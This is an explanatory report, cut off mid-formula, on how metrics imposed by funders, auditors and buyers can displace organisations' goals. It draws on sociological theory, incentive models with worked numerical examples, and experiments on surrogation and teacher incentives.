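# How metrics demanded by funders, auditors and buyers can displace an organisation's own goals

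## What goal displacement is, and how outside accountability can cause it

Goal displacement happens when people in an organisation come to pursue a means, such as a rule, a report or a score, in place of the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose a charity was founded to help people who have been out of work for years, and a government department starts to pay it a fixed fee for each client it places in a job. Its caseworkers soon start choosing applicants with recent experience and a driving licence, because they are easy to place, and people who have been out of work for years wait longer than they did before the fee.

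The charity in this example is under external accountability: it must report to, or open itself to checks by, an outside party that controls its money, its permission to operate or its sales. When that party is a funder or regulator rather than the people the organisation serves, the usual term is upward accountability. The check is often an audit, in which someone other than the organisation being examined compares its work or records with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Hospitals, schools, aid agencies and suppliers to large companies all face such demands. More recently, so do companies that develop AI models, which publish test results and admit outside evaluators. Outsiders have good reason to make these demands, because they are paying for or relying on work they cannot watch, and an organisation that answers to nobody can waste money for a long time before anyone notices.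 Few people dispute that the demands sometimes distract an organisation from its goals, but there is disagreement about how often this happens and under what conditions.

### From the devoted official to the outside funder

The standard definition of goal displacement comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in a 1940 essay reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). He wrote that following the rules begins as a means and becomes an end in itself, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". According to Merton, a bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it demands strict devotion to its rules. Officials come to treat the rules as absolute rather than as serving a purpose. They then cannot adapt to a case the rules did not foresee, and the discipline that makes the office efficient in general makes it inefficient in that case. Merton's example was Bernt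 Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. The US naturalisation bureau refused him citizenship papers because the voyage to Antarctica had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had sailed on a ship under the American flag as a member of an American expedition.

A generation before Merton, Robert Michels studied the German socialists. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* (2018) summarises his finding that the survival of a revolutionary party's organisation came to take precedence over the revolution. Philip Selznick found a similar change in the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to develop a poor river basin in the American South. He reported in 1949 that the TVA had come to oppose conservation policies it was originally meant to promote.

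Merton and Michels both put the cause inside the organisation. Merton's official expects a job for life, promotion by seniority and a pension, all of which reward him for conforming. To be sure of discipline, the bureaucracy instils stronger feelings about duty than the work strictly needs, which Merton compared to the safety margin an engineer builds into a bridge. The excess feeling then shifts from the aims of the office to the details of its rules. Outside pressure plays little part in this account, and Merton remarked that the client of a public monopoly, unlike the customer of a private firm, cannot go elsewhere when dissatisfied. Michels (1966), in *Oligarchy*, a selection from his *Political Parties* of 1911, traced the power of party leaders mainly to "tactical and technical necessities". Ten thousand members cannot settle current business in an assembly, so they delegate it to people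 who become salaried experts and are then hard to remove. Critics have objected that Michels gathered too much under one heading. The entry *Michels, Robert* counts ten distinct developments that he called oligarchic, of which the displacement of goals is only one, and some of them may well occur without the others.

Selznick's case of the TVA fits less neatly, because the cause lay partly outside the organisation but nobody had set it a numerical target. Instead, the TVA gave up some of its purposes to gain allies. According to Besharov and Khurana (2012), in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, it chose to run its agricultural programme with local agencies. This won it powerful local and national friends and kept it alive long enough to build up its work in electrical power, but it also left the TVA defending the interests of one relatively prosperous group of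 farmers. In a talk for his book's fiftieth anniversary, republished by Hirsch, Baol and Lancaster (2015) in *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, Selznick was still warning against letting co-optation, the winning over of outsiders by bringing them in, compromise too many of an organisation's good aims.

When a funder, an auditor or a buyer writes the rule, it can displace the organisation's goals even if nobody inside becomes attached to it. Merton's mechanism depends on such attachment, but a charity director who needs next year's grant may pursue the placement fee while thinking it foolish. The organisation also loses the power to correct a rule that fits badly. A bureau can in principle amend its own procedures, but a grantee has to persuade someone else, who may be using the same formula for fifty other grantees and not want to reopen it. The outsider also sees less of the work than a manager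 would, and so is likely to pick whatever can be counted from a distance.

In the classic *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995, updating a 1975 article) argued that simple, quantifiable standards may succeed in highly predictable kinds of work but are likely to cause goal displacement anywhere else. One of his cases is an insurance company that tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, but those who received too much mostly kept quiet, and new employees soon learned the local norm, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The firm chose that measure itself, so goal displacement doesn't require an outsider, but several of Kerr's other cases involve one. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer covers the contractor's costs and adds a fee, and so rewards spending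 while hoping for thrift. In his account, universities use grades to motivate students and give them feedback. Because graduate schools and employers select on grades, the grades come to matter more than the knowledge, and students act rationally when they turn to term-paper services.

The same literature also gives a reason to expect outside checks to help. If organisations drift away from their goals unprompted, as Merton and Michels believed, an outsider with a metric may be the only person in a position to notice. The charity in the invented example might have spent the ten years before the fee running pleasant workshops that got nobody a job. In that case, the fair comparison is with the charity as it was, rather than with an ideal one that never strayed. Economists have used formal models of incentives to predict more exactly whether outside checks will help or cause goal displacement,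 and Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, has attempted the same with his theory of audit.

### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms cover nearby ground, and writers on the subject often run them together. The placement fee can serve to tell them apart.

Gaming means working on the figure instead of what it stands for, by falsifying it, reclassifying cases or neglecting what nobody counts. The charity games the fee if it records a placement for a client who had already found the job herself. Its staff can do this knowingly for one afternoon a month and spend the rest of their time helping people as before, and the money from the false entries might even pay for that help. Gaming becomes displacement when the organisation starts to direct its effort by the figure. Choosing the clients who are easy to place is both gaming and displacement.

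An organisation can game a test extensively without displacing its own goals, as Volkswagen appears to have done. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the German carmaker had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, according to the agency, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. These facts don't require that the company had once pursued clean air and lost sight of it because of the test. The more natural reading is that it wanted to sell diesel cars and used the software to pass the test, which undermined the regulator's goal rather than its own. Someone who believes the company's "clean diesel" advertising expressed a sincere purpose could still call this displacement, but would need evidence that Volkswagen had at some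 point spent money on cleanliness for its own sake and then diverted that money because of the test.

Decoupling means adopting a policy or a report for outsiders while daily work goes on unchanged. For example, the charity sends the department a policy on assessing each client's needs, but the caseworkers never open it. This takes some paperwork and is somewhat dishonest, but it may leave the goal intact, and it can even protect the work from a bad demand. Brunsson (1986), drawing on studies of Swedish municipalities, described organisations that must reflect inconsistent norms in their surroundings and still get things done. They may reflect these norms in their structures, processes or outputs. On a view like his, some gap between what an organisation shows and what it does can be a way of coping with conflicting demands.

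In means-ends decoupling, staff carry out the required practice faithfully, but it does little for the goal. For example, every client of the charity might sit through a ninety-minute assessment whose results nobody uses. This is close to displacement, and it becomes displacement if caseworkers used to spend that time on work that served the goal, such as telephoning employers. If the department paid for extra staff to do the assessments, they are useless but don't take time away from that work.

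In surrogation, people come to believe that a measure of a goal is the goal itself. For example, a director asked how many people the charity has helped might give the number of placements and see no difference between the two. Displacement concerns what the organisation does, and one can occur without the other. A director who thinks the fee is nonsense but reorganises the whole charity around it has displaced the goal without surrogation. At Volkswagen, whoever designed the software must have understood exactly how passing the test differed from being clean.

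Two so-called laws from the 1970s concern the measure more than the organisation. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Placements may have been a good guide to how much the charity helped people until the department began to pay for them. But false entries alone could break that link without changing anyone's purpose. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. This distortion is closer to goal displacement, but the law describes pressure on a social process as a whole and can hold where no particular organisation had a goal of its own to lose. Neither law specifies how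 large the effect is or the threshold at which it begins.

### A working test

With so many near neighbours, it helps to fix in advance what would count as displacement by an outside demand. The following test is this report's own; none of the authors above proposed it. All of its conditions have to hold:

1. The organisation had stated the goal before the outside demand arrived.
2. Attention, money or decisions then moved towards the measure.
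3. The organisation served the original goal worse than it would have done without the demand.

An organisation's mission statement may not be a good guide to its earlier goal. Kerr, borrowing from the sociologist Charles Perrow, distinguished official goals, which are deliberately vague and offend nobody, from operative goals, which specify where the money will come from and what will have to be given up. A charity's promise to help the unemployed is an official goal. Its budget from the year before the fee, or its old rules for admitting clients, is better evidence of what it was trying to do. Organisations have also never set their goals in isolation. Thompson, an American theorist of organisations, treated goal-setting as a question of what society wants done or can be persuaded to support. If the charity and the department openly agree that it will now serve people who have recently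 lost their jobs, the charity has changed its goal, and calling that displacement would use a technical term to disguise disapproval of the change.

The easiest part of goal displacement to document is the shift of effort towards what is measured, because it shows up in budgets, timesheets and minutes, and staff will usually talk about it. The shift alone is weak evidence of displacement, since most outside measures are meant to redirect effort, and sometimes the effort goes where it should have gone all along.

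It is hard to show that the goal fared worse than it would have otherwise, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the incentive. Another of Kerr's cases illustrates this. In Broward County, Florida, three court-appointed experts examined each elderly or disabled person whose competency was in question. A psychiatrist earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence, though the examination was the same. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 (95 per cent) ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fee schedule created a bad incentive, but its effect on the verdicts is unknown because Kerr, who clearly expected readers to infer one, gave no figure for a county with a flat fee. Such a county might have recorded 94 per cent, perhaps because families and lawyers brought only clear cases to court, or it might have recorded 60.

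Other obstacles are less obvious. The measure under pressure can't be used as evidence about the goal, for the reason Goodhart gave, and often no other figure is available, which is why the outsider chose a proxy in the first place. The demand also tends to come with money, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Without the department's contract, the invented charity might have closed and helped nobody, but it might have done better still with the same sum on other terms. A critic and a defender of the fee can therefore both be right, because they may be making different comparisons. Where the funder had a real choice of terms, the effect of the demand itself should be judged by comparing different terms for the same sum.

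Some kinds of evidence show better than others what would have happened without a measure. An experimenter can randomly assign people to work with or without one and compare the results, though usually in a small, artificial task. Official records, such as those of waiting times in the English health service, cover real organisations over years and sometimes include a neighbouring country or region that did not have the target. Researchers can also compare an organisation's reported results with a second measure on which no money depended, as they have done for job training, schools and vaccination. Case studies and interviews bring researchers closest to the people who decide how to spend the day, and often let them observe attention shifting as it happens. But an interviewee who says that reporting has crowded out the real work is comparing the present with a past she remembers or an alternative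 she imagines.

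## What economic and sociological theories predict

Economic and sociological theories both predict that outside measures can displace an organisation's own goals. Economists ask how a person who responds to rewards will divide her time, while sociologists ask what an organisation will change, or appear to change, to get the money and approval it needs from outsiders. The theories differ on which organisations are at risk and on whether the effect outlasts the reward.

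### Paying for one task among several

For a long time, the economic theory of incentives could not describe this problem. In its standard model, a principal pays an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. The agent's output depends partly on effort and partly on luck, so a bonus for output makes the agent work harder but also makes their income less certain. The best contract balances these effects. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admitted to "continuing embarrassment" that this model cannot even express the title of Kerr's article on rewarding A while hoping for B. The model has no B because, apart from wages, the principal cares only about the output that earns the bonus.

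Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supplied the missing B by giving the agent several tasks. One of their examples is a proposal, controversial at the time, to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher can work on the basic skills that the tests cover or on curiosity and creative thinking, which they don't. If both draw on the same limited energy, a bonus for scores moves effort from untested to tested teaching as well as adding to the total. In the simplest version, where nobody can measure the untested teaching, the best bonus b for tested teaching is:

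b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more tested and untested teaching. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one makes the other more tiring. The denominator contains the earlier trade-off over risk, where r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the scores. The subtraction in the numerator comes from having two tasks. If the scores have no noise, tested teaching is worth 3, untested teaching is worth 4, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best bonus is 3 − 4 × ½ = 1, a third of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If C₁₂ were three-quarters of C₂₂, the best bonus would be zero, even though the scores are perfectly accurate and basic skills are worth having. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative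 and the bonus should be larger than 3.

In one of their models, a homeowner hires a builder, who can work on finishing on time, which she can measure, or on careful work and helpful advice, which she can't. She wants both, but without some care the job is worthless to her. The builder minds only how much he works in total, and he is content to do a certain amount without a bonus. Under a flat fee he does that amount and divides it as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for punctuality, each hour he spends on care reduces his pay, so he stops taking care altogether. The flat fee is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

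The sudden switch is partly an artefact of assuming that an hour of one task is exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. A builder with some pride in his work would move only part of his attention. The assumption that he does some good work without a bonus is more important for goal displacement, because a builder who would otherwise do nothing has no effort to divert.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model to explain why performance pay is rarer than economists had expected. Contracts for commercial buildings commonly reward timely completion, while contracts for remodelling a home seldom do, although delays can badly disrupt a household. They argue that this is because commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can check its quality as well as its timing. They add that homeowners' frequent design changes may also be a reason, since these would nullify such a clause. They also cite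 studies of electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff. Prendergast (1999) predicted more generally that complex jobs will typically lack explicit performance contracts. The theory gives no reason to avoid these contracts where the job is narrow and easy to check. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a firm that installed car windscreens, where output rose after the firm moved from salaries to piece rates, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new terms suited a different workforce.

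Besides weakening the reward, a funder can split up the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer does best to put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones. A government department could likewise pay one organisation per job placement and give another a fixed grant to work with people who have been out of work for years. But this only works if the tasks can be separated. If the same adviser has to earn a client's trust and then find him a job, two contracts will mostly lead to disputes over who did what.

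The principal in the model keeps the bonus weak because it wants both tasks done. Similarly, a department that understood the model and shared the charity's goal wouldn't set a placement fee strong enough to displace that goal. Displacement therefore requires a further condition, such as a department that misjudges the uncounted work, or several funders that each assume another is paying for it. The department may also care only about placements, in which case the fee works as intended and only the charity loses.

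### Alignment between the measure and the goal

A funder has to choose a measure before deciding how strongly to reward it. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises performance measures by the two properties in its title. Risk is the extent to which luck affects the measure. Distortion concerns the direction in which the measure pushes effort, and it can be represented geometrically.

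Suppose a unit of effort on one task adds 3 to the value of the work and a unit on another adds 4. Written as an arrow, these value weights are f = (3, 4). A measure that counts only the task worth 3 has the weights g = (1, 0), which is an arrow along the first axis. The smaller the angle between the two arrows, the better the measure is aligned with the value. Baker used the cosine of this angle as his index. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squared it and showed that the result has a direct meaning. If the agent doesn't mind risk and effort costs take the simplest quadratic form, the squared cosine is the best surplus the measure can achieve, as a share of the ideal:

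cos²θ = (f·g)² ÷ ((f·f)(g·g)) = 3² ÷ (25 × 1) = 0.36

Suppose each unit of effort is worth 3 on the first task and 4 on the second, and the cost of effort on each task is half the square of that effort. Ideally the agent would put 3 units into the first task and 4 into the second, producing a value of 25 at a cost of 12.5, a surplus of 12.5. If only the first task earns a bonus, he puts no effort into the second. The best bonus, 3 per unit, leads him to put 3 units into the first task, producing a value of 9 at a cost of 4.5. The surplus is then 4.5, or 36 per cent of the ideal.

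A crude measure can still do well by this standard. Giving both tasks equal weight, g = (1, 1), misstates their relative importance but still yields a squared cosine of 0.98. On these assumptions, a funder loses far more by leaving a task out than by getting its weight somewhat wrong.

According to Gibbons, Baker also used his model to correct the common mistake of judging a measure by how closely it has tracked the goal in the past. A firm's accounting earnings and its share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both, but a manager who is paid a bonus on earnings will neglect the long-term investments that only the share price reflects. Similarly, the charity might place more clients in jobs and do more lasting good during a boom, so its old records would show a close correlation between the two. The department couldn't tell from that correlation how caseworkers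 will behave once it starts to pay for placements, which is one way to understand Goodhart's law.

Budde showed that when tasks interact, the funder has to compare the effort a measure brings out with the ideal effort, so the cosine between the two sets of weights is not enough. If work on each task makes the other easier, a one-sided measure does less harm. With Budde's more general formula and the same weights as before, a moderate interaction of this kind raises the share from 36 to 68 per cent. *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (Schnedler, 2008) found that the best measure is tilted towards the tasks that the agent finds easy, rather than aligned with the value. According to its working-paper version, a perfectly aligned measure is sure to beat an equally responsive misaligned one only if all tasks are equally difficult and have no spill-overs. A funder who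 knows what the work is worth, but not how difficult the tasks are or how they interact, can therefore still pick the wrong measure.

Funders can also pay for better measurement. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) models a principal who can buy additional measures to bring what is measured closer to what the principal values. The worse the free measure, the more it is worth spending, but the spending never fully makes up for a bad free measure. Hiring a supervisor to do the measuring creates a further incentive problem, since the principal can't observe how hard the supervisor looks, and the same problem arises with an outside auditor. Thiele also mentions the University of Rochester's business school, which changed how it evaluated and rewarded its staff in the early 1990s. With better measurement, teaching, which had been neglected, improved significantly, but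 research output fell.

Outsiders often require an organisation to meet a threshold, such as a pass mark or a quota. Gibbons treats the gaming that thresholds encourage as separate from any fault in the measure. A reward for reaching a fixed total gives people no reason to keep working once they reach it. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers earned bonuses only if profits rose on the previous year, and they kept profits growing steadily by manipulating the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance. A better-aligned measure would not have removed their motive to shift results from one year to the next.

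By itself, the cosine result describes a missed opportunity more than a displaced goal. The agent in the model does nothing without a bonus, so a measure that achieves 36 per cent of the ideal is better than no measure. Gibbons notes that the model's simple effort costs also rule out tasks that compete for the agent's attention. To show displacement, a model needs staff who already work towards the goal and must take time from one task to spend it on another.

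### A worked example

The following example was made up for this report, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The invented charity's staff have 10 hours to divide between two tasks. They spend h₁ hours placing clients who are nearly ready for work, which the department counts, and h₂ hours with people who have been unemployed for years, which it doesn't. The value of their work to the mission is 6√h₁ + 8√h₂, so each further hour on a task adds less than the one before.

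Staff who care only about the mission divide their time so that the last hour spent on each task adds the same amount to mission value. The ratio of counted to uncounted hours is then 6² to 8², or 36 to 64, so they spend 3.6 hours on the counted work and 6.4 on the uncounted work. The resulting mission value is 31.6.

The department now offers a reward that adds 6√h₁ to what the staff pursue. They behave as if the value of their work were 12√h₁ + 8√h₂, so they divide their hours in the ratio 144 to 64, with 6.9 hours on the counted work and 3.1 on the rest. Measured output, √h₁, rises 39 per cent, from 1.90 to 2.63. Mission value falls 6 per cent, to 29.8, although the charity's annual return to the department would look very successful.

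How much harm the reward does depends heavily on its strength:

| Reward added | Counted hours | Uncounted hours | Measured output | Mission value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 6.4 | unchanged | 31.6 |
| 1.5√h₁ | 4.7 | 5.3 | up 14% | 31.4 (down 0.6%) |
| 6√h₁ | 6.9 | 3.1 | up 39% | 29.8 (down 6%) |
| 18√h₁ | 9.0 | 1.0 | up 58% | 26.0 (down 18%) |

A weak reward does almost no damage, because at the original division of time an hour is worth about the same on either task, so little is lost by moving a few hours. As the reward grows, each increase adds less output on the rewarded task and takes hours from other work that is worth more and more. In this example, a funder can therefore get some accountability with little harm, provided it keeps the reward weak.

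The department's money might also pay for more staff time. If the charity had 12.5 per cent more hours, 11.25 instead of 10, it would return to a mission value of 31.6 even while following the fee. Clients as a whole would then have lost nothing, although those out of work longest would still get only about half the time they had before. The same extra hours without the fee would have produced 33.5, and that is the better comparison for judging the fee itself rather than the grant.

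So far the example has assumed that the staff divided their time perfectly before the department arrived, so any reward could only make the division worse. Suppose instead that they had come to prefer long workshops with the long-term unemployed, and acted as if the counted work were worth 2 rather than 6. They would spend 0.6 hours on placements and 9.4 on the rest, for a mission value of 29.1. The same reward of 6√h₁ would now lead them to split their time evenly, and mission value would rise by 7 per cent, to 31.3. Whether this reward displaces the goal or restores it depends on how the staff divided their time beforehand. Anyone who accepts Merton's and Michels's view that organisations drift from their goals without outside pressure should expect rewards to restore those goals fairly often.

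The charity's board can offset the fee's effect through its choice of director. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) model a manager who divides a fixed resource between two aims, one measured well and the other badly. They found that the principal, who both hires the manager and sets the reward, does best to appoint someone who cares more than the principal does about the badly measured aim, because the manager's convictions then counteract strong rewards on the well-measured one. In the charity's case, a director who valued the uncounted work at 16 rather than 8 would respond to the fee by choosing exactly 3.6 and 6.4 hours. But here the board hires the director while the department sets the fee, and the department may raise it when placements fall short.

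Companies that profess environmental and social aims often pay executives almost entirely in shares, and critics have called their claims window dressing. Chaigneau and Sahuguet argue that such a company may be relying on an executive's convictions because it can't measure those aims well enough to pay for them. A gap between an organisation's stated aims and what it rewards is therefore weak evidence that those aims have been displaced, unless one also knows whom it hires.

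In all of these models, staff know what they are neglecting. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argue that people often don't, because a specific target narrows what they notice. They cite an experiment in which students proofread a paragraph for a business-school brochure. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both grammar and content errors than students told to correct one or the other. In another experiment, participants choosing stocks had targets for both quality and quantity, and they gave up quality when both targets were difficult. Adding a quality target to correct a one-sided measure may therefore fail if the targets are too hard. Laboratory studies of surrogation test a related possibility, that people come to mistake the measure for the goal.

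### Dependence, ceremony and faithful compliance

The economic models assume that the organisation wants the money. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), tried to explain how much control the money gives the funder. Under their resource dependence theory, an outsider has more power when the resource it supplies is important, when it can choose who receives that resource, and when there are few other suppliers. Its power is also greater when it can see whether the organisation has complied and when other demands do not conflict with its own. A charity that gets 70 per cent of its income from one department will therefore follow that department's metrics more closely than a charity that gets 7 per cent from each of ten departments.

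Organisations also try to escape such control by finding new funders, merging, or lobbying to change the terms. Selznick's TVA, which gained powerful allies by giving local agencies a part in its farm programme, fits this theory well. Pfeffer and Salancik are less helpful on what the organisation has lost, because they treated it as a coalition of groups with different interests, whose effectiveness depends on which group is judging. On that view, the placement fee gives the department more influence and the long-term unemployed less, and one would need a further argument to show that the charity had a goal of its own that was displaced.

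An organisation can also obtain approval without changing its work much. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because their society regards them as rational and proper. A planning office or a grievance procedure brings legitimacy, and with it money, whether or not it improves anything. But the structures may obstruct daily work or contradict one another, so organisations let their activities differ from their formal policies, avoid close inspection, and rely on everyone's good faith. Meyer and Rowan called such compliance ceremonial, and their account is the original theory of decoupling.

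The charity's unread policy on assessing clients is an example. It can shield good work from a harmful demand, but it can also protect bad work. The charity that had drifted into running pleasant workshops would use the same policy to keep the department from noticing.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), argued that this arrangement becomes harder to keep up as monitoring spreads. When funders ask for evidence that staff follow a policy, staff follow it. A gap then opens between the required practice and the result it was supposed to produce. This is means-ends decoupling, and Bromley and Powell expected it to divert resources from core goals and lead to repeated reforms. Stricter checks may therefore fail to cure window dressing. They may turn the unread policy into the ninety-minute assessment, which is an improvement if the assessment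 works but otherwise leaves the charity worse off than when nobody read the policy.

### Decoupling against colonisation

Michael Power applied similar ideas to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes two opposite ways an audit can fail. In decoupling, the organisation keeps the audit away from its main work, often by appointing special staff to deal with it. In colonisation, the values and habits that make auditing possible spread through the organisation until they shape how people understand their own work. Power was particularly interested in what an organisation must do to become auditable. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they examine the systems that control it, and the organisation has to build systems that produce records they can check.

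These outcomes conflict. Decoupling protects the organisation's goal but makes the audit nearly useless to the outsider. Under colonisation, the organisation may pass every audit because it now does what auditors can check, and this work replaces the original goal or at least crowds it. A charity's appointment of a compliance officer could be a sign of either. She may deal with the department so that caseworkers never have to think about it, or she may sit in on every meeting about which clients to accept.

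Suppose the charity in the worked example decouples by spending one of its ten hours on paperwork and dividing the other nine in the old proportions. Mission value falls to 30.0, a loss of 5 per cent, compared with 29.8 under the placement fee. A researcher with figures for the mission alone could hardly tell these charities apart, although one still spends nine-tenths of its time pursuing its goal and the other has reorganised its work around the fee. She would need timesheets or admissions records. Decoupling does little harm to the mission only when the paperwork is light. If the paperwork took two hours, the decoupled charity would do worse than the one that reorganised around the fee, since eight hours in the old proportions produce only 28.3.

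Staff behaviour after the reward ends should distinguish colonisation from the economic account. In the worked example, staff value the mission throughout, so if the department abolishes the fee they immediately return to 3.6 and 6.4 hours. Colonisation implies that they would not, because by then the charity has hired people who are good at placements, promoted the most productive of them and built its weekly meetings around the count. Many of its staff now see placements as the job itself. Few funders withdraw a measure while leaving the money and everything else unchanged, so researchers can rarely make this comparison.

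Power gives no firm rule for when to expect decoupling and when to expect colonisation, but resource dependence theory suggests part of one. An organisation with many funders, contradictory demands and few inspections has the motive and opportunity to decouple. If a single dominant funder can see the organisation's daily work, it has little chance to decouple, and colonisation becomes more likely. This is an inference from combining the two theories. An organisation could also move from one outcome to the other, for instance if the officer it hired to keep auditors away gradually became its most influential manager.

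*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of American law schools, develops the broader concept of reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because someone is evaluating, observing or measuring them. This can happen without a contract or even a demand. One mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If applicants take a small difference in a published ranking seriously, the higher-placed organisation attracts better applicants and the difference becomes real. Another is commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into quantities on a common scale, which draws attention to small numerical gaps and away from whatever the scale leaves out.

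The cosine in Baker's model can't capture reactivity, because the weights f and g stay fixed while the agent responds to them. If applicants, donors and employers also respond to the measure, a high score brings benefits of its own, and pursuing it may be a sensible way for an organisation to serve its original goal. Reactivity can also have good effects as well as bad ones. A hospital that washes its instruments more carefully because an inspector is coming is reacting to measurement, but the measurement hasn't displaced the hospital's own goals.

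### Intangible goals

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, claimed that intangible goals are the easiest to displace. One economic reason to believe this is that funders cannot easily pay for an intangible result, such as restoring people's confidence, so they reward something else that competes with it for the charity's time. A second reason, which has little to do with pay, is that staff are less likely to notice when an intangible goal is being displaced. Staff who are losing sight of a tangible goal, such as vaccinating every child in a district, will sooner or later meet an unvaccinated child, but a charity that restores less confidence than it used to may never find evidence of the decline.

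An intangible goal may be both easy to displace and easy to protect, depending on how closely the funder can watch the daily work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a hard-to-measure goal is displaced only if someone strongly rewards a competing task, and a sensible principal who considers the goal important rewards nothing strongly. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, the principal hires people who care about the goal. Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation with vague outputs to find decoupling easy, because outsiders can't tell from the results whether it follows its own policies.

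Intangibility also makes the claim hard to test. An organisation with a vague goal often has no written record of what it gave up to pursue that goal, so researchers may be unable to show that it ever had the goal. Researchers can best document cases where the goal is fairly tangible and has an independent measure, such as a worker's later earnings or the number of children actually vaccinated. If Warner and Havens were right, those goals are the least likely to be displaced, and the best evidence would tend to understate the problem.

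### Frequency and size

None of these theories gives an estimate of how often outside demands displace goals, or by how much. The 6 per cent loss in the worked example comes from invented weights. In the table, the loss ranges from under 1 to 18 per cent as the reward grows, and with a different starting point the same reward produces a 7 per cent gain. To calculate the figure for a real charity, a researcher would need to know what an hour of its uncounted work is worth.

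The frequency of displacement is no easier to predict. If funders generally understand the problem and share the organisation's goal, the multitask model implies that displacement should be uncommon, because they will keep their rewards weak. If funders are often mistaken or want something different, displacement could be very common, but the model can't be used to estimate how often they are. The sociological theories, by contrast, fit too many outcomes. A sociologist can call it decoupling if work went on unchanged after an audit, and colonisation if the work changed. Unless she has said in advance which to expect in that organisation, neither result is evidence against her theory. A laboratory experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties because she designs the task and so knows exactly what the uncounted work is worth.

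## Experiments on measures, incentives and auditors

When a manager pursues the measure that sets her pay, an observer usually can't tell whether she has mistaken the measure for the goal (surrogation) or only wants the money. Accounting researchers have used laboratory experiments to test whether the terms of pay change how people think about a measure. Economists have run larger trials in schools and factories, where they could also record unrewarded results.

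### Surrogation in the laboratory

Companies use measures such as survey scores to track strategies they cannot observe directly, such as pleasing customers. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) gave surrogation its name and explained it by attribute substitution, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's idea that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. In surrogation, a manager asks whether a decision will raise the survey score instead of whether it will please customers.

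In two experiments, Choi and colleagues compared pay based on one measure of a strategic aim with pay based on several measures of the same aim. As they had predicted, surrogation was more common with a single measure. A likely reason is that several measures will sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the aim itself. The department that funds the invented charity might therefore do better to base payment on placements, earnings a year later and clients' own ratings together, even if each is a poor measure. But extra targets can fail if they are too hard, as in the stock-picking experiment. A director with three targets may understand that none of them is the mission and still not have time to meet them all.

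*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), by the same three researchers, tested whether managers who take part in setting the strategy are less prone to the error. The researchers found that choosing the strategy reduced surrogation, but were surprised to find no reduction from deliberating about it. If this carries over to funders, a department gains little protection by consulting charities about its objectives and then setting them itself. But a charity has usually chosen its own mission, and the department chooses only the measure. Charities might therefore be less prone to surrogation than company managers who receive both the strategy and the measure from head office, though the experiment did not test this.

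These experiments support the causal claim that the terms of pay and a manager's part in the choice affect how she uses a measure. They are a poor guide to how often the mistake occurs in working organisations. A director with fifteen years in the job may make the mistake less often than a newcomer because she has met clients every week, or more often because she has grown used to quarterly returns.

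### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 the Dutch charity International Child Support began offering prizes to teachers in western Kenya whose pupils did well in district exams. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) evaluated the scheme in 100 primary schools that the education ministry considered especially in need of help. Fifty of them, chosen at random, could compete for the prizes. The charity judged each school on the average score of its upper grades, or on its improvement, and rewarded all the upper-grade teachers in a winning school. First prize was a suit worth about $51, and the lesser prizes were tableware, tea sets and bed linen.

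The charity did not want teachers to push weak pupils out, so it counted everyone enrolled at the start and gave a very low mark to any pupil who missed the exam. That mark was 0 for the English essay and 15 out of 100 in each of the other six subjects, where a pupil could expect about 25 by guessing. By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead of the comparison schools on this formula. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile.)

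Glewwe and colleagues worked out where the gain came from. If p is the share of pupils who sit the exam and T is their average mark, a school's average under the formula is:

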